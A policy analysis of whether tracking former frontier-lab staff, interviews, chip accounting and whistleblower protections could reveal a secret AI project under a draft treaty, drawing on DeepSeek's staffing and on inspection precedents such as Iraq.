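The Hoover Institution's 2025 study found one Google affiliation among the 201 DeepSeek authors with known institutions, or 0.5 per cent. If a secret project hired 150 people independently from a similar population, the chance that none had such an affiliation would be 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 47 per cent, so the chance that at least one did would be 53 per cent.

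The Google record may belong to someone else with the same name. If so, the study found nobody from the strict frontier labs, but the true share for companies that hire like DeepSeek could still be above zero. If it were 1.5 per cent, a group of 201 people would include no alumni of those labs about one time in 20. The data are therefore consistent with any share from zero to about 1.5 per cent.

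Adding interns and the wider group of labs makes a large difference. At least five of the 201 DeepSeek authors, or about 2.5 per cent, had trained at Microsoft or Nvidia as students. The table gives the chance that a team includes at least one person on the inspector's list.

| Share of hires on the list | Basis | Team of 15 | Team of 150 | Team of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The Google record is genuine | 7% | 53% | 78% |
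| 1.5% | Highest share that fits finding nobody | 20% | 90% | 99% |
| 2.5% | Known interns at the wider group of labs | 32% | 98% | over 99% |

These figures are probably too high for a real secret project, because people aren't hired independently of one another. Former colleagues tend to follow each other to new jobs, so alumni cluster in some teams and are absent from others. If they always arrived in pairs, the 53 per cent would fall to 31 per cent. A government that knew about the list could avoid everyone on it, which would reduce the chance to zero.

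A project that avoided hiring former frontier-lab staff would have to do without their experience, but that might not delay it for long. The labs that frontier-lab alumni founded in 2023 reached near-frontier level only a few months before DeepSeek.

Inspectors also have to recognise which former staff are real leads. Suppose the list has 5,000 names, and each year 2 per cent stop publishing or take a job they won't discuss, usually for ordinary reasons such as illness or work at an unannounced start-up. That makes 100 leads a year, of which perhaps one is real. The draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country. Each needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A researcher going quiet would rarely be enough to get an inspection approved,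 so inspectors would first need other evidence, such as a large purchase of chips by the researcher's new employer.

### Noticing a project and listing its staff

One former frontier-lab employee can be enough to reveal that a project exists. But if such employees make up only 0.5 per cent of the staff, inspectors need much more information to find out who else works on it.

Inspectors could work outwards from the first name they found. Zhihong Shao and Zhibin Gou, for example, had worked together as Microsoft interns before they worked on R1, so an inspector who had found one could have asked about the other, then about their supervisors and fellow students. Some treaties would need a full list of a team's members, for instance to make sure that the team didn't start again elsewhere after inspectors had shut it down.

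This method depends on identifying the first researcher, and DeepSeek's openness makes that look easier than it would be with a secret project. Shao's name was on DeepSeek's paper about its mathematics model in February 2024, three months before V2, but anyone reading that paper already knew that DeepSeek existed. A secret project would publish nothing, so the inspector would have to notice that Shao had stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed that the nuclear physicists had. Young researchers frequently stop publishing, often because they have left research.

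The DeepSeek case weakens the tracking of former staff most when inspectors want to prove that no secret project exists. Harack and colleagues explain that a government can show what a known team is doing but can hardly show that there is no other team. They describe a partial solution for chips. The world has a limited number, so the more inspectors account for, the fewer a hidden project can have.

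The same method would work for people if the number of capable people were fixed. If only 5,000 people could help train a frontier model, and inspectors knew what 4,900 of them were doing, a secret project could have at most 100. But DeepSeek taught recent graduates to do this work within a year or two, and universities produce more graduates every summer. Even a perfect record of everyone who has ever worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would not include these graduates.

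### Would another list work better?

Inspectors could instead track people who publish AI research, graduates of certain universities, or everyone now employed at declared AI companies. A longer list catches more people but puts more innocent people under observation.

| List | Approximate size | Share of DeepSeek's team it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | unknown, probably thousands | one person at most, on published evidence |
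| The same, with interns and the wider group of labs | unknown, probably tens of thousands | at least five people |
| Present technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | nobody before DeepSeek was known, almost everybody since |
| Active AI researchers | 70,000 | most |
| Computing graduates of ten leading Chinese universities over ten years | perhaps 100,000 | most |

The 70,000 figure is the estimate of conference attendance, a rough stand-in for the number of people who publish. The Hoover study found affiliations for most of DeepSeek's authors, so a list of published authors would probably include most of the team. A list made in 2023 might have missed many of them, since some may have published nothing before they joined. The estimate of the number of graduates is based on the assumption that each university produces 1,000 a year in computing and related subjects.

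The cost of interviews wouldn't rule out the longer lists. If each interview took two inspectors one day, 5,000 interviews would keep about 45 inspectors busy for a year, and 70,000 would need about 640. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, so 70,000 interviews would be expensive but possible.

Intrusion is a bigger problem. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A list based on universities would be especially unfair, because it would place tens of thousands of people under suspicion for where they studied. A list of current employees is easier to justify, because they chose to work for a company that the treaty regulates, and the company can tell applicants about the monitoring.

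Even the list of current employees would leave out capable people in less obvious places. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for machine-learning researchers at 403 consulting firms that offered AI services. They were looking for people who could work on AI safety, but an inspector would face much the same search. Their central estimate was that 1,121 of the firms' roughly 3.27 million employees had strong research skills, with an 80 per cent range of 252 to 3,165. If that is right, consulting firms alone employ more than a fifth as many such people as the top AI companies.

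Their work also shows how hard it is to identify these people by name. Schons and colleagues built keyword filters and language-model classifiers to judge LinkedIn profiles, and tested them on 585 profiles that human reviewers had rated. The final method recognised 79 per cent of the experts and correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of everyone else. But experts are so rare in these firms that false positives would far outnumber them. Applied to all 3.27 million employees, the method would flag about 890 experts and 242,000 other people, so only about one in 270 of those flagged would be an expert.

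Schons and colleagues could still estimate the total by correcting for known error rates, but an inspector who needs names can't use that correction. Starting with a list that has a higher share of relevant people helps a lot. Suppose 5,000 of the 70,000 conference attendees had the skills to build a frontier model. With the same error rates, the method would flag 3,950 of them and 4,810 others, so nearly half of the flagged people would be relevant. In practice it would wrongly flag more people, because conference attendees resemble frontier researchers much more than the average consultant does.

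The method would also work poorly in China. Schons and colleagues searched only in English and warn that LinkedIn covers some regions poorly. LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. Their results can be badly wrong even for a famous American company. Where they lacked full profiles and relied on keywords, they estimated that Anthropic had nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees.

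The best compromise is probably to monitor the current staff of declared companies and follow the people who leave. That list is short, and inspectors using it would have noticed Luo Fuli's move from DeepSeek to Xiaomi. They could add a lighter check on published authors, based only on public papers, and interview someone only if other evidence also raised concern. Neither measure would reliably find a project staffed entirely by new graduates.

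### Would other signs have given DeepSeek away?

DeepSeek worked in the open, so defenders of people-based verification can fairly say that an inspector would have found the company in 2023 without a list of anyone's former employees. But a project banned by treaty would not publish papers, job notices or descriptions of its cluster, though it would still need chips.

Under the draft treaty, a large stock of chips would be a strong sign of a project like DeepSeek's. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s had about as much computing power as 3,300 H100s, or about 200 times the limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. Training V3 on 16 H100s would have taken about 20 years. A similar project would therefore have to acquire thousands of chips illegally, deceiving suppliers and inspectors as well as avoiding former frontier-lab staff.

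It might succeed. A cluster like Fire-Flyer II uses too little electricity to stand out, so inspectors would have to follow the chips from the factory. If the disputed report about V4 is right, smugglers have already got around export controls. The draft treaty would make smuggling harder by tracking all new AI chips, but inspectors would also have to locate the millions companies have already bought.

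Research is easier to hide than training. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett that found developers had worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would not require monitoring of a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no way to find them all. A ten-person team could do banned research on such a cluster. At an alumni share of 0.5 per cent, the chance that the team included an alumnus would be only 5 per cent. Alumni-based tracking is therefore weakest for the projects that chip tracking is also likely to miss.

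A small team would eventually need a large cluster to test whether its methods worked at full scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. Such reviews could expose the team's work even if nobody knew who its members were, unless the team had a large hidden cluster.

### Could a secret project do what DeepSeek did?

A secret project might lack several of DeepSeek's advantages, especially in recruitment. It could offer money but no public reputation or chance to publish, and it would have to approach candidates without revealing too much to those who refused. Scher proposes exploiting this need for secrecy by having investigators pose as recruiters for secret projects, which would make real offers harder to trust.

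Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. This guess applies best to companies and private researchers, because a government that ran the project itself could promise its staff immunity from prosecution.

A government without DeepSeek's advantages could compensate in other ways. It could pay for everything and wait for years. It could also transfer experienced people from DeepSeek, ByteDance or Alibaba, an option that hardly existed when Liang began. This would speed up the project but make it easier to notice, since inspectors would already know these companies and could see that dozens of their best engineers had left. Using new graduates instead would avoid this risk, but the government would have to train them in secret on a large number of chips.

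The reply that a secret project couldn't copy DeepSeek is fairly convincing for a private company, which would struggle to hide both its chips and its recruitment, but much less so for a large state, the violator that Scher and Thiergart worry about most.

Automation could make every kind of people-based verification harder. If AI agents made researchers ten times as productive, as Luo Fuli's account of her team at Xiaomi suggests, 15 people could do the work of 150. If 0.5 per cent of researchers were frontier-lab alumni, the chance that the team included at least one would then fall from 53 to 7 per cent. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Once they can do nearly all of it, a hidden project will need computing power but hardly any experts. Baker and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because people may still manage such projects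 and build the data centres, and any of them could report a violation.

### Could an agreement slow the spread of know-how?

A secret project started under the treaty would have less new published work to learn from than DeepSeek did, because the draft would forbid anyone to publish, teach or fund the research it prohibits. Scher suggests that companies also protect their unreleased methods and data.

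Scher concedes that such secrecy would delay a hidden project at first but would give no lasting assurance that the project had stopped. A valuable method can be short enough for one person to remember and pass on, and DeepSeek's existing papers and models would remain available.

The ban could still slow later progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a model as good as V4-Pro would need a twenty-seventh of the original 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.7 × 10²³, which is below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. If the ban stopped most of this progress, a secret project would still need a large cluster, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding.

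A ban would also make some lists of experts more complete. If only a few companies had a method when the treaty took effect, and nobody could legally teach it afterwards, the people who knew it would form a fixed group, and inspectors could try to account for all of them. Tracking former frontier-lab staff would make more sense for such methods than it does today. It would still miss anyone who discovered the method independently, as DeepSeek's researchers did when OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret.

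### How would travel limits affect interviews?

An interview is useful only if the person can speak freely, which may be difficult for Chinese researchers. Chinese authorities have reportedly advised leading AI experts against travelling to the United States, but this is not a general ban on leaving China, so interviewers could still meet researchers in a third country such as Singapore.

Scher and Thiergart recommend something similar, with interviews in neutral places and guarantees of safety for interviewees. But a government that discourages its experts from visiting the United States will probably not want to send them abroad to answer questions from American officials. The draft treaty lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to make sure the interviewers behave properly. Someone on a secret project is unlikely to admit it with an official from that government in the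 room.

Travel limits also make it harder to become a whistleblower. The draft treaty promises asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers and their families, but they have to leave the country first. A researcher who regularly attends conferences abroad can ask for protection on one of those trips. If leading researchers rarely travel, asking to leave with a spouse and children would attract attention.

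The travel limits also weaken a useful warning sign. If most Chinese researchers attended conferences in America, inspectors might notice when a few stopped going. But researchers on a secret project no longer stand out if the authorities tell all the leading experts to stay away.

The United Nations faced a similar problem in Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists without officials present and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Despite this right and the threat of war behind it, the inspectors had conducted no interviews abroad when they withdrew in March 2003.

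Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear verification. But a government can also refuse for other reasons. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed earlier inspections because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found none of the weapons stockpiles the American and British governments had expected. China would have similar reasons to keep its AI researchers at home, since they know commercial and perhaps military secrets whether or not a banned project exists.

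Routine interviews would avoid part of this problem. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, limited to a narrow set of agreed questions. If everyone at a declared company had such a meeting every year, attending one would not mark anyone as a suspect or an informer. China might accept this more easily than a sudden request to fly a particular engineer to Geneva. But the meetings would miss new graduates working on a secret project, because they would cover only declared companies.
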